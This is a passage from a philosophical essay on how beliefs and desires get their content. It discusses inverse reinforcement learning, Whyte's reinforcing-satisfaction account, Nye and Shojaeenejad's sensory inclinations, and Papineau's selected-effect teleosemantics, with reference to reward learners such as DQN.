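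Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we know more about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward, except the rescaling familiar from utility theory, can make the learner settle on a worse policy.

Two such learners may be impossible to tell apart even during training. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives these bonuses with one that doesn't but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The two make the same updates throughout, and under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. So behaviour that we might attribute to a difference in reward could equally come from a difference in initial expectations.

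### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Its methods usually assume that the agent knows what its actions lead to and plans well, apart from random slips. Even under these assumptions, behaviour in a single environment does not determine the potentials. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and adds that no amount of data removes the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general kinds of situation and action, and notes that behaviour also leaves the rewards for actions the agent never takes undetermined.

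*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that we can always fit an agent's behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it. If an animal goes left 90% of the time, the reward for going left is log 0.9, or about −0.11, and the reward for going right is log 0.1, or about −2.30. On the standard model of an agent that makes random slips, an agent with these rewards behaves exactly as observed without needing to look ahead. We therefore can't tell from the animal's behaviour in this environment whether it goes left to reach distant food or simply likes going left.

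We could tell these two animals apart by moving the food. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify its rewards, up to a constant. This holds for rewards that depend only on the situation and the action. A bonus like the one Ng and colleagues describe, which depends on where the learner ends up, cancels in every environment, so no such test can detect it.

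The problem becomes much worse if the agent's beliefs may be false. For an agent with 10 situations and 2 actions, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 211 unknowns, which describe its rewards, its beliefs about what each action leads to and its discount rate, but only 10 numbers that describe its behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that in research on how people travel, models that leave something out can attribute the effects of beliefs to preferences. If a commuter avoids a bridge because she wrongly believes it is closed, a model that omits her belief will represent her as disliking the bridge.

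*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the agent plans well. It describes a person by a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. It proves that any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A strong chess player may want to win and plan well, or want to lose and always choose the worst move for losing. Watching more games would not show which, since both players could make the same moves in every game.

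Choosing the simplest explanation may not pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses the reward and the planner. It may be even simpler to say that the person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann expect an accurate account of human preferences to be more complex, since it would have to specify people's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue that an accurate account would be more complex but do not prove it, and their argument assumes a programming language that can express such reversals briefly.

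Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these. The success principle is one such assumption. It rules out the perverse chess player, whose true beliefs lead him to frustrate his desires, but it does not rule out swapping food and water, because the animal is rational on both readings. Still, Armstrong and Mindermann assume only that we know how the person would behave in every situation. They do not consider how the person came to behave that way, which Whyte and Papineau use to determine the content of desires.

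### When the goals are known

If we know what an agent wants, we can learn a good deal about what it believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who worked out what professional tennis players believe about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game when they serve. The researchers could do this because it is reasonable to assume that servers want to win, though they also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

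Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a general result of this kind for agents that take goals as instructions. In one of their examples, a robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice tells us which option is more likely to work. By giving an agent many such choices, one can estimate the probability P that a given action will lead from one situation to another. The error in the estimate is at most

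√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can pursue in sequence, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible performance. If P is 0.5 and the agent performs perfectly, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and 0.01 for n = 5,001. In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that cannot observe everything and that act partly at random.

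The method does not work for an agent whose goals all concern the next step, because its choices don't usefully limit these probabilities. For other agents, it reveals how the actual environment works, because we assume that they do well in it. Richens and colleagues show that if we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model of the environment, the same method recovers that model, including any mistakes in it.

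Success semantics needs this order of explanation, from goals and behaviour to beliefs. But the researchers write the goals themselves, in a formal language they already understand. Nobody has written goals for the animal at the fork, so we still have to explain what makes d1 a desire for food.

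## Desire content as what reinforces and ends the desire

One answer is that d1 is a desire for food because food makes it go away. A hungry animal is restless until it eats. Bertrand Russell based a definition of desire on this pattern in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He calls a series of movements a "behaviour-cycle" if it tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result comes about. The result that ends the cycle is its purpose, and the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts. This defines desire without referring to the animal's beliefs, as success semantics requires.

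Russell thought of desire as "a push, not a pull". On his account, discomfort keeps the animal moving until the discomfort stops. People also form beliefs about what will stop the discomfort, and these can be wrong. Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, notes that on this view we discover our own desires the same way we discover other people's, by inferring them from behaviour.

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch. Russell makes an exception for accidents, but by these he means physical forces that move the body mechanically. The exception doesn't cover the punch, which ends the search for an apple by removing the appetite.

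Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, considers whether the theory could be repaired by saying that a desire is for the result that *tends* to end behaviour of that kind, since searches for apples seldom end with a punch. Griffin replies that this helps only if we already know which behaviour counts as searching for apples, which the theory was supposed to tell us.

### Adding reinforcement

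There is another difference between the punch and the apple. Someone who finds an apple in the kitchen is likely to try the kitchen again when they next want one, but nobody repeats what got them punched. Fred Dretske had already used reinforcement to explain content in 1988. In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), J. T. Whyte combined it with Russell's idea. Whyte proposed that, for a set of "basic" desires, the object of a desire is the outcome that makes the desire go away and also strengthens the behaviour that led to it. This is reinforcing satisfaction. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, spells the account out. A desire D is for an outcome G if and only if there is some action A such that:

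- D causes A, A causes G, and G makes D go away; and
- D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in the future.

A person who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and gets some. The desire goes away, and next time they want chocolate they are more likely to go to the fridge. A glass of sour milk can also end a desire for food, but it doesn't make the person more likely to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry.

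This account would settle what the animal at the fork wants. If it is in d1 and b1, goes left and eats, d1 goes away, and the animal becomes more likely to go left when it is next in d1 and b1. If it had found water there, d1 would still be driving it. So d1 is a desire for food, and the reading that swaps food and water is wrong. Nor is d1 a desire for a pebble, because finding a pebble doesn't make d1 go away.

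Dretske looks at which outcomes have strengthened behaviour in the past, whereas Whyte looks at which outcomes *would* strengthen it. Shojaeenejad points out that, on Whyte's account, even a creature that came into existence by chance a moment ago could have desires. On this view, a record of past learning is good evidence of what a desire is for, but doesn't determine it.

Papineau's *The Teleological Theory of Representation* raises two objections to theories like Russell's. Eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, so some desires seem to grow when we satisfy them. Other desires go away because we fail to satisfy them, as in the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Whyte's second condition answers the objection about the fox, because giving up doesn't make the fox more likely to jump for the grapes next time.

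Someone who keeps eating peanuts is a harder case. Whyte discusses a similar one, in which someone drinks a cup of tea and then wants another, and says that a new desire has replaced the first. But we can't tell from watching someone reach into the bowl again and again where one desire ends and the next begins. We count two desires because we already think of them as desires for two different peanuts. To avoid assuming this, Whyte would need independent evidence, perhaps from the brain, that one state had ended and another had started.

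The account handles desires that are more specific than the words we use for them well. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) gives the example of Millie, who says truly that she wants to drink some milk but won't touch the spoiled milk in her fridge. The paper concludes from how she is disposed to act that spoiled milk would not satisfy her desire. Whyte's test gives the same result, because drinking spoiled milk would not make her more likely to drink it again.

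### Unnoticed cherries and imitation cherries

Whyte saw that his definition needed work. Suppose Prema wants some cherries, and someone slips a bag of them into her handbag without her noticing. She has what she wanted, but if she never finds out, this may not make her any more likely to repeat what she did. Or suppose she wants to eat real cherries because she thinks they are healthier than imitation ones, but she can't taste the difference. Eating an imitation would end her desire and send her back to the same stall. On Whyte's definition, she wanted a cherry or an imitation, which is the same problem as with the plastic ice-cream.

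In an example from Shojaeenejad, an investor sends money to a fraudulent company and watches the figures on the screen go up. Although the investor wants more money rather than higher figures, seeing the figures rise quiets that desire, at least for a while, and encourages the investor to send more.

Whyte requires the outcome to end the desire and strengthen the behaviour under normal conditions, and explains these conditions in terms of better perception. The object of a desire must still have both effects however much the person's perception improved. With better perception, Prema, who wants cherries, would notice the ones in her handbag and could tell real cherries from imitations. Whyte appeals to perception because it would be circular to define normal conditions as those in which people stop wanting something only when they get it. Normal conditions can't be the usual ones either,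 because people could be wrong most of the time, for instance if nearly all the cherries on sale were imitations.

Better perception doesn't help in every case. Shojaeenejad imagines an outside force that paralyses someone who wants cherries and makes them chew and swallow some. The person gets the cherries without doing anything, so there is no behaviour to strengthen. Shojaeenejad proposes requiring only that the outcome tends to strengthen any behaviour that leads to it, which seems a reasonable change.

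Anandi Hattiangadi (2007) made a more serious objection. She argued that to decide what counts as an improvement in my perception, "assumptions have to be made about what I want". Howard Nye and Meysam Shojaeenejad (2024) reply in *Success Semantics, Reinforcing Satisfaction, and Sensory Inclinations* that we could define an improvement without mentioning desires, as an ability to respond differently to more of the differences in the world.

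They argue that applying this definition brings the circularity back, and this version of the charge is convincing. If Prema could tell subatomic particles apart, we could learn very little from her reactions about whether she wants cherries now. The relevant improvement lets her tell real cherries from imitations, and we choose it because we already know what she wants. Better perception might also change her desires. With a finer palate, she might come to want only cherries of one exact acidity. Most cherries would then no longer end her desire, but it wouldn't follow that she doesn't want ordinary cherries today. Whyte would have to exclude improvements that alter the desire, which he could do only by knowing what the desire was for.

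### Desires for one's own sensations

Nye and Shojaeenejad think Whyte chose the wrong desires as basic. Whether Prema's desire goes away depends on whether she *believes* she has real cherries, so her desire can't come before her beliefs in the way the theory requires. They keep Whyte's original definition, without the normal conditions, and apply it only to what they call sensory inclinations. These are urges to have, continue or stop certain experiences of one's own, such as those involved in hunger, thirst and itching.

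An inclination towards the taste of cherries ends when the taste comes, and the taste reinforces whatever behaviour produced it. This can happen in an infant or a vole that has no beliefs about its own experiences. The imitation cherry is no longer a counterexample, because the inclination was for the taste and the imitation provides it. An adult who thinks she craves real cherries might discover she was wrong if imitations end her craving just as well.

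Whyte's definition seems to lead in this direction anyway. Eating a cherry may leave the craving unchanged if a heavy cold keeps someone from tasting it, while the taste without a cherry would end the craving. So the taste is a better candidate than the fruit for what ends the craving and strengthens the behaviour. But some later event in the brain presumably switches the craving off, so it is less clear why we should stop at the taste. Shojaeenejad allows that the basic desires might not be for felt experiences at all, as long as their objects are states of the creature itself, which its reinforcement mechanism can detect directly.

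### From sensations to supermarkets

Nye and Shojaeenejad then work outwards from these inclinations. Shojaeenejad's thesis illustrates the steps with cherry-flavoured juice:

1. A person has an inclination towards the taste of cherries, and Whyte's definition gives its object.
2. This inclination combines with a simple belief to cause behaviour. The belief's truth condition is whatever would make such behaviour satisfy the inclinations behind it, for example that something in the fridge tastes of cherries.
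3. These simple beliefs combine with further desires, such as a desire to keep a bottle of cherry-tasting juice in the fridge. The object of such a desire is the result that the person's actions would bring about if the simple beliefs were true.
4. These desires help to fix the truth conditions of further beliefs, such as the belief that a certain supermarket stocks the juice, and so on.

Only the desires in the first step depend on reinforcing satisfaction. A person can therefore be wrong about whether there is cherry-tasting juice in the fridge, and can stop wanting to buy it before getting any.

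Whyte had sketched a similar construction. He needed one because some desires can't be basic, such as the desire for cremation, which is satisfied only after death. Chandler argues that Whyte's construction can't explain the content of non-basic desires. By Whyte's principle, a belief's truth condition is what would ensure the success of actions based on it and *any* desire. If a belief combines only with basic desires to cause actions, it can't help us explain the content of any others. If it also combines with other desires, we need to know their content before we can work out the belief's truth condition.

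Nye and Shojaeenejad avoid the dilemma by using, at each step, only the desires they have already explained. This lets the construction start, but it leaves fewer actions to compare when we try to isolate what a belief is about, which was already a difficulty for success semantics. Chandler also notes that actions based on true beliefs often bring about much more than the person cares about. The third step therefore has to separate the object of a desire from the action's side effects, and it can no longer use reinforcement to do so.

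Sensations may themselves represent things. A pain in the foot, for example, might represent damage to the foot, in which case a desire to be rid of the pain already involves a representation. Nye and Shojaeenejad suggest that a different theory, based on what normally causes a sensation, could explain such contents. Alternatively, success semantics could explain them together with the inclinations, because we can say what ends an inclination without first saying what the pain represents. The first suggestion leaves the contents of sensations to a causal theory, which would need its own account of error.

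The main drawback is that the most basic desires are all for inner states. At the fork, d1 is now an inclination towards certain sensations of eating rather than a desire for food, and b1 represents that going left will lead to those sensations. Nye and Shojaeenejad accept that if someone put a creature's brain in a vat and connected it to a program that produced the same sensations in response to the same commands, features of the program would make the creature's simplest representations correct. They think a creature can come to care about real cherries as opposed to perfect imitations, but only once it can represent what causes its experiences. They leave the details for another occasion.

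Those details matter because if all of a person's beliefs so far are about what will look or taste like a cherry, their truth doesn't guarantee that the person gets a real one. It is hard to see how a desire defined by what those beliefs guarantee could be a desire for real cherries. Until someone supplies the missing steps, the account explains desires for sensations better than it explains the desires Whyte started with.

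### The trip to the corner shop

Papineau also objects, in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, that people can satisfy a desire without reinforcing the means they used. He often satisfies his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he has never come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. He concludes that reinforcement can't define satisfaction. This objection would apply even if we could always identify the right outcome.

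The example rests on a view about what reinforcement is for. Suppose going to a certain place generally leads to food. An animal could benefit from this by acquiring a derived desire to go there, much as a reinforcement learner comes to assign value to situations that lead to reward. Or it could notice the connection and go there when it wants food. Papineau thinks the first method is more primitive. Creatures that can work out what to do from their beliefs don't need every success to strengthen their desire for the means, and such strengthening might harm them.

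A defender of Whyte could reply that Papineau asks for too much. Whyte says that success makes us more likely to use the same means when the same desire returns, not that it makes us want the means for its own sake. People who find chocolate at the corner shop do tend to go back there, but their beliefs may be enough to explain this. If I buy chocolate there on the day the shop closes for good, I satisfy my desire but become less likely to go there the next time I want chocolate. So for people who act on their beliefs, the effect of success on later behaviour depends on what they learn from it.

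The objection has less force against Nye and Shojaeenejad, who need reinforcement only for sensory inclinations. Shojaeenejad suggests that a pleasant taste strengthens the behaviour that caused it even in someone who would bet that the behaviour won't produce the taste. He offers this empirical claim as plausible but cites no experiments. If it is true, reinforcement is independent of the person's beliefs in the cases where the theory needs it to be.

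Papineau's own alternative is to look at the results that desires have the function of producing when they combine with beliefs.

### Strengthening without satiety

Learning from reward resembles one half of Whyte's account, because an outcome such as a rise in DQN's score strengthens the behaviour that preceded it. Papineau's point about the corner shop is less of a problem for a learner that cannot reason about means and ends, because it has only the method he calls primitive.

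The account also requires that getting what is desired ends the desire, but nothing in the basic reinforcement learning loop has to end when the reward arrives. If DQN scores points and the same situation comes up again, the same move is worth as much as before, and the program is as ready to make it. A chess program does stop playing when it wins, but it also stops when it loses, because the game is over. Whyte could say that each point satisfies one desire and that another immediately takes its place, as he says of the second cup of tea. But the program may have no state that ends when it scores a point, and no new state that replaces it.

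A designer could give a learner something like hunger. The description of the situation might include a number that rises over time and falls when the learner eats, with food bringing reward only while the number is high. The learner would then look for food, stop once it had eaten, and be more likely to look in the same place when the number rose again. Designers can therefore choose whether getting something stops the learner from seeking it, since the basic mathematics of reward doesn't require this.

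Reinforcement alone doesn't tell us which desire an outcome satisfies. Food and water both strengthen an animal's behaviour, but only food ends its hunger and only water ends its thirst. Whyte's account uses this difference to distinguish the two desires. Suppose, however, that a program gets one point whenever it reaches food or water, whatever has happened before. Both outcomes strengthen the behaviour that led to them, but the program has no state that one outcome ends and the other doesn't. By Whyte's test, it has neither a desire for food nor a desire for water.

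## Desire content as selected effect

On Papineau's theory in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a desire is for a certain effect if some past process of selection favoured the desire because it produced that effect. Suppose that wanting salty food led our ancestors to eat it, and that the salt did them good. The desire is then for salty food, even if every handful of peanuts makes people want another, because the theory does not require a desire to end when people get what they want.

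The process may be natural selection or learning within a single lifetime. Papineau imagines a woman who keeps wanting to go to a certain spot in a park and isn't sure why. She might go for the flowers or for the restful atmosphere, and everyday psychology may be unable to say which. On his theory there is still an answer. If she keeps wanting to go because earlier visits were restful, then rest is what she wants, whatever she would tell a friend. (If the flowers and the rest both kept the desire going, its history gives us no reason to choose between them.)

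On this account, a belief's truth condition is whatever ensures that actions based on the belief have the effects for which selection favoured the accompanying desires.

Papineau offers the theory as a discovery about desires, like the discovery that water is H₂O, since people don't think about selection when they say what a friend wants. He therefore needs evidence that selected effects match the desires we ordinarily attribute to people. He points out that two people who want ice-cream may be in quite different physical states, yet both tend to get ice-cream if their beliefs are true. He thinks this would be an incredible coincidence unless selection had favoured those states because they led to ice-cream. The argument works well for desires that people often satisfy, but much less well for desires that nobody has ever satisfied, because they have no record of success to explain.

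### The general schema

In 2016 Papineau put the theory in a more general form that also covers creatures without beliefs and desires. It borrows two terms from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A producer makes a representation, and a consumer acts on it. They can be two animals or two parts of one animal. The schema has four elements:

- R is the representation.
- B is the behaviour with which the consumer responds to R.
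- E is the end that the consumer has the function of achieving.
- C is the condition that ensures that B brings about E.

R then represents C, and it is true if C obtains.

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call they look up, which helps them survive if there is an eagle overhead. The call therefore means that there is an eagle, even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. A false alarm wastes only a glance, while a missed eagle could kill the monkey, so a call that is usually false may still be worth having.

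Suppose a thirsty woman goes to the kitchen tap. The consumer is her desire for water, and its end E is to get water into her body. R is the state that directs her to the tap, and B is walking there, turning it on and drinking. B gets water into her body if the tap is working, so C is that the tap is working. If the pipes have frozen, R is false. When she wants to wash a cup, R serves a different desire, but her success still depends on the tap working.

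### Why thirst is for water

Thirst has a series of useful effects: the animal drinks, water enters its blood, it survives, and it has offspring. Selection favoured thirst because of this whole series, since thirst would have given no advantage if drinking had never helped animals survive. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau raises the same problem about sex. The desire for sex exists because sex led to conception and children, but people often want sex without wanting either.

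Papineau's solution uses an idea from Karen Neander, who asked which failures show that an organ is malfunctioning. A heart that does not pump is malfunctioning, but if oxygen does not reach the muscles, the heart may be working perfectly and the fault may lie in the lungs. Pumping is therefore the heart's specific function, the most immediate selected effect that belongs to the heart and not to the larger system around it. Similarly, the specific function of thirst is to get water into the body, and thirst has performed that function even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from doing any good. Papineau identifies a desire's satisfaction condition with its specific function, so thirst is a desire for water, not for survival.

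Papineau argues that selection gave us desires for food, warmth and sex, rather than a single desire for offspring, because our ancestors could seldom have worked out the means to having offspring. The short-term goals were easier, and people who achieved them usually did well enough at reproducing. We clearly do have these goals, because we pursue them even when they don't help us reproduce. For example, people go on eating chocolate after they have accepted that it only makes them fat.

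It is harder to explain why the specific function of thirst isn't something even more immediate than getting water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the first effects of a desire are bodily movements, and reports that philosophers disagree about whether specific functions fully settle what a desire is for. Neander's test seems to make the problem harder. If the woman finds the pipes frozen, nothing is wrong with her thirst, because it made her go where she believed she would find water. By that reasoning, the function of thirst is only to get her moving.

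A note in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* gives a different test, on which the purpose peculiar to a desire is the result it leads us to pursue whether or not we believe that result will bring about anything further. The woman would stop walking to the tap if she thought it was broken, but she would still want water if she thought it wouldn't improve her chances of having children. The test therefore picks out water, as it should. But it depends on what she believes about means and ends, and a desire-first account is not supposed to mention the content of beliefs yet.

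Papineau could avoid this by looking only at the desire's history. On the occasions that mattered for selection, thirsty animals knelt at streams, licked leaves or bit into fruit. The first useful effect these different movements shared was that the animal took in water. This still leaves open whether thirst is for water in the mouth or water in the stomach, but our ordinary idea of thirst is hardly more exact.

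### A frog without desires

A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves past, whether or not it is a fly. Jerry Fodor argued that a theory based on selection cannot determine whether the state that causes the snap represents a fly or a small, dark, moving thing, since a healthy frog responds to both. Papineau replies that the state's content depends on the condition for success, not on what triggers the state. Catching a speck of dirt never helped a frog, so the state does not represent small, dark things in general.

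The frog still catches the fly, swallows it, digests it and eventually breeds, so its state might represent a fly, something to fill the stomach or a source of nutrients. A desire would decide between these, because the state would represent whatever the frog wanted, such as a fly or nourishment. But frogs do not seem to have desires. One channel of visual information guides their hunting, another steers them round obstacles and a third makes them jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can impair one of these abilities and spare others, which suggests that frogs have no central system that uses information for whatever goal is active.

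Papineau used to conclude that the visual signal has no single content. It represents one thing if we treat it as part of the system for catching prey, and another if we treat it as part of a larger system for feeding. By 2016 he had changed his mind. We can explain how the feeding system works by saying that one part catches prey and another swallows it, without mentioning the visual signal. We need the signal only to explain how the first part catches prey. It therefore belongs to the catching system, whose specific function is to catch flying insects, and it represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

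This answer depends on whether the frog has been divided into systems correctly, and other philosophers who appeal to functions reach different answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan's theory implies that the frog represents food. Neander's implies that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes and brain do not respond to nutritional value and so selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. The disagreement matters less for people, because their desires can settle what their beliefs are about.

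### The kimu and the colour red

Paul Pietroski invented a story to show that a theory based on useful effects can get content badly wrong. The kimu are simple, colour-blind creatures, and predators called snorf hunt them at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a state that red things trigger and a tendency to approach those things. Every morning it climbs a hill towards the red sunrise. The snorf are bad at climbing hills, so this kimu and its descendants survive, and the mutation spreads.

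It is natural to say that the new state represents red, and that the kimu climb because they like to see it. On Papineau's theory, however, the state represents something like the absence of snorf, because kimu were saved by being away from the snorf and never by seeing the sunrise. Pietroski thinks this is absurd. The kimu would eagerly run into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there, and a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one.

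Papineau replies that we are imagining more than the story contains. We picture creatures with general-purpose colour vision, who could also use the state to find apples or avoid blood. If they did, the theory would assign the state a different content. A kimu looking for apples does not need the place to be free of snorf, and one escaping from snorf does not need it to contain apples. The state contributes to all these activities the information that something there is red, and other states connect red with apples or safety. So the more ends a state serves, the more neutral its content becomes. If the state only ever takes the kimu away from danger, Papineau sees nothing wrong with saying that it represents safety.

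This reply is convincing about creatures like us, whose beliefs serve many desires. It also explains why the simple kimu seem such a strong counterexample, since we find it hard to imagine seeing red without being able to do anything else with what we see. But it doesn't exclude from the content the conditions that all of a creature's activities share, such as gravity and enough oxygen. Some of Millikan's interpreters would leave these out because they hold whether or not the state occurs, unlike the presence of flies, which varies with the frog's signal.

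That deals with constant conditions but not occasional ones. A fly does a frog no good if it carries a disease or a crow is waiting nearby, so the signal might seem to represent a healthy fly with no crow about. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system would have to receive information about diseases and crows before it could have the function of signalling their absence. This may well be right, but it makes content depend partly on what the signal's producer can detect. Papineau wanted to explain content by the success of behaviour alone, so he could not adopt this answer without changing his theory.

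### Beliefs that are useful when false

The man with the fast watch caught his train by luck, but some false beliefs may help their owners regularly. Evolution may have disposed soldiers to believe that they won't be hurt, even when they probably will, because those who believe it do not flinch. Most people also reportedly overestimate their own social standing, which may make them more enterprising. Papineau does not vouch for the biology in either case. If a belief's truth condition is the condition under which it serves its function, then the soldier's belief seems to be true in many cases where he gets hurt.

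Papineau replies that such beliefs have two functions. Large earlobes may help an animal both to hear and to regulate its temperature, and selection may favour them for both reasons. Likewise, one function of the soldier's belief is to stop him from flinching. Another, which all beliefs share, is to guide action so that it satisfies the desires behind it. Only this second function determines the belief's truth condition.

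*The Teleological Theory of Representation* illustrates the difference with Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unharmed than win the battle. Someone persuades him that he won't be hurt, so he joins in, and he is wounded. The belief made him fight, but it could have got him what he wanted only if it had been true. Similarly, a man who overestimates his popularity may enter a popularity contest to win Papineau's hypothetical $100 prize. His confidence may do him good in life, but he won't get the money unless people like him.

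All beliefs have the function of guiding action towards what we want, while only a few have the function of boosting courage. This gives us a reason to choose the first function, beyond the fact that it gives the right answer. The soldier's belief also stops him from flinching whether or not he is hurt, so its function of boosting courage gives us no rival truth condition.

The reply is less secure if a belief has only ever been useful for its side effect. Suppose the tendency to believe "I won't be hurt" spread only because it kept soldiers in the line, and that no soldier ever got what he wanted by acting on it. Selection would then have favoured the belief only for keeping soldiers in the line, and not for helping them satisfy their desires, which is the function Papineau needs. He could say that the belief gets this function from the general system that produces beliefs, or that it is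 made up of concepts, such as the concept of injury, that guide successful action elsewhere. Both answers give the belief a content that its own history does not supply, which Papineau also has to do for many desires.

### Wanting to visit Mars

Nobody has been to Mars, so no desire to visit Mars has ever led to a visit. Neither evolution nor learning can have favoured the desire for having that effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports similar counterexamples, which it traces to Berent Enç and Barry Loewer. A man may want to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, which perhaps nobody has wanted before. People sometimes want to die, although dying has never helped anyone survive or reproduce. They want sunny weather, which their wanting can't bring about, and some want to change the past.

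Papineau's definition allows for selection of the ability to form a type of desire, not just of the desire itself. Perhaps our ancestors benefited from being able to form desires to go to new places, a type that includes both the desire to visit Mars and the desire to visit Venus. But if the type includes both, its history doesn't determine which planet someone wants to visit, and if it includes only desires to visit Mars, it has no history of success. The ability may explain why people have such desires, but not what makes one of them about Mars.

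A better reply starts from the concepts that make up the desire. People have often wanted to visit their relatives and have done so, which helps to determine what the concept of visiting stands for. The concept of Mars occurs in beliefs that guide successful action. For example, a woman who bets that she can find Mars in the night sky will win only if she has a true belief about where it is. We can then combine the two concepts and say that the desire to visit Mars is for a visit to Mars. Papineau says something similar about beliefs that nobody can act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that he could extend this to desires, though it adds that someone would need to work out the details.

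The explanation would then proceed in stages, rather like Nye and Shojaeenejad's. Selection determines what the basic desires are for, these desires help to determine the truth conditions of beliefs, and the concepts in those beliefs and desires can combine to form new desires. Papineau has the advantage that his basic desires can be for food and water instead of sensations. But we also need to explain why a desire made up of these concepts is for a visit to Mars. We could know what each concept stands for without knowing what they represent in combination.

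Millikan's idea of a derived function could fill this gap. A chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to whatever is behind it. When the chameleon sits on a branch of an unusual brown, its skin has the function of matching that brown, even if no chameleon has ever been that colour. The function of the new colour derives from the function of the mechanism. Honeybee dances are a closer parallel because they have parts that vary independently. The direction of a dance indicates the direction of nectar, and its duration indicates the distance. Other bees can follow a dance that combines a direction and a distance no bee has combined before, because past dances that followed the same rule led bees to nectar.

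Papineau applies this to thoughts such as "old tables make good toothpicks", which he doubts anyone had before he wrote it down. Desires could work the same way. In the past, people combined concepts to form desires, and these desires often led to the results that the combinations described. If that is why we still have this ability, then the same rule makes a visit to Mars the content of the new desire.

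This also helps with the desire to die. A bee that makes a mistake may send others to an empty field, but its dance still means that there is nectar there. Similarly, the system that forms desires may produce one that is bad for the person who has it, and the rule still determines what that desire is for. The desire to change the past is more difficult. A function can go unfulfilled most of the time, as with sperm, but it is odd to say that a state has the function of doing something impossible. It would be better to say that the function belongs to the system for forming desires, and that the rule gives each desire its satisfaction condition. Papineau's simple claim that every desire is for the effect it has the function of producing would then hold only for the basic desires.

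### New functions within a lifetime

Garson and Papineau, in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, add that learning can create functions that evolution did not supply. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One connection in its brain makes it try to eat red things, and another makes it try to eat blue things. Only the first leads to food, so it survives and the second disappears. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat. Eating benefits the rat only if the thing is edible, so activity in that connection represents something edible, even if none of the rat's ancestors ever encountered these red things.

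Garson and Papineau argue that learning can itself give behaviour a function. Another explanation is that the function is derived: evolution gave the rat its ability to learn, so whatever the rat learns could get its function from that ability. Garson and Papineau admit that the two explanations usually give the same result, but they think the results differ for addiction. Drugs such as cocaine cause the brain to release dopamine, a chemical that strengthens the connections behind whatever the animal has just done. The drugs provide none of the benefits for which the learning system evolved. It still seems right to say that an addict's behaviour has the function of getting cocaine. That function can't derive from the purpose of the learning system, so Garson and Papineau conclude that it comes from the learning itself. Their conclusion depends on counting such learning as a kind of selection,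 which some philosophers dispute.

Learning of this kind explains how someone could come to want cocaine, or a food that their ancestors never tasted. It can't directly explain the desire to visit Mars, because nobody has gone there and found it rewarding. At most it can supply some of the concepts used in that desire. Garson and Papineau borrow a suggestion from Millikan about how it might do so. Suppose a man has a single concept for candyfloss and fibreglass insulation, which look alike to him. He eats some candyfloss and concludes that the stuff is sweet, then tries the fibreglass and concludes that it isn't. The contradiction leads him to drop the concept or divide it in two. A concept of a particular planet could survive this process if observations of the planet kept agreeing with one another.

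But concepts survive this process because they produce consistent judgements, not because they help people get what they want. If many of our concepts get their content this way, the content of the beliefs and desires that use them does not depend only on successful action.

Kingsbury also argues, in *Learning and Selection* (2008), that even if we acquire concepts by selection, this is not enough to give functions to the beliefs we form from them. Papineau can answer that the functions come from the system that combines the concepts, as with the bees. But this answer applies only to creatures that have such a system and whose earlier combinations led to success. A creature that cannot combine concepts could want water, or anything else that selection has favoured it for seeking, but it could not want to visit Mars.

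## Whether learning from reward gives internal states a function

No part of DQN was inherited from ancestors that survived and reproduced, so if the selected-effect account applies to such a program, the selection must happen while the program learns. Papineau's *The Teleological Theory of Representation* counts learning within a lifetime as selection that can give a desire its purpose.

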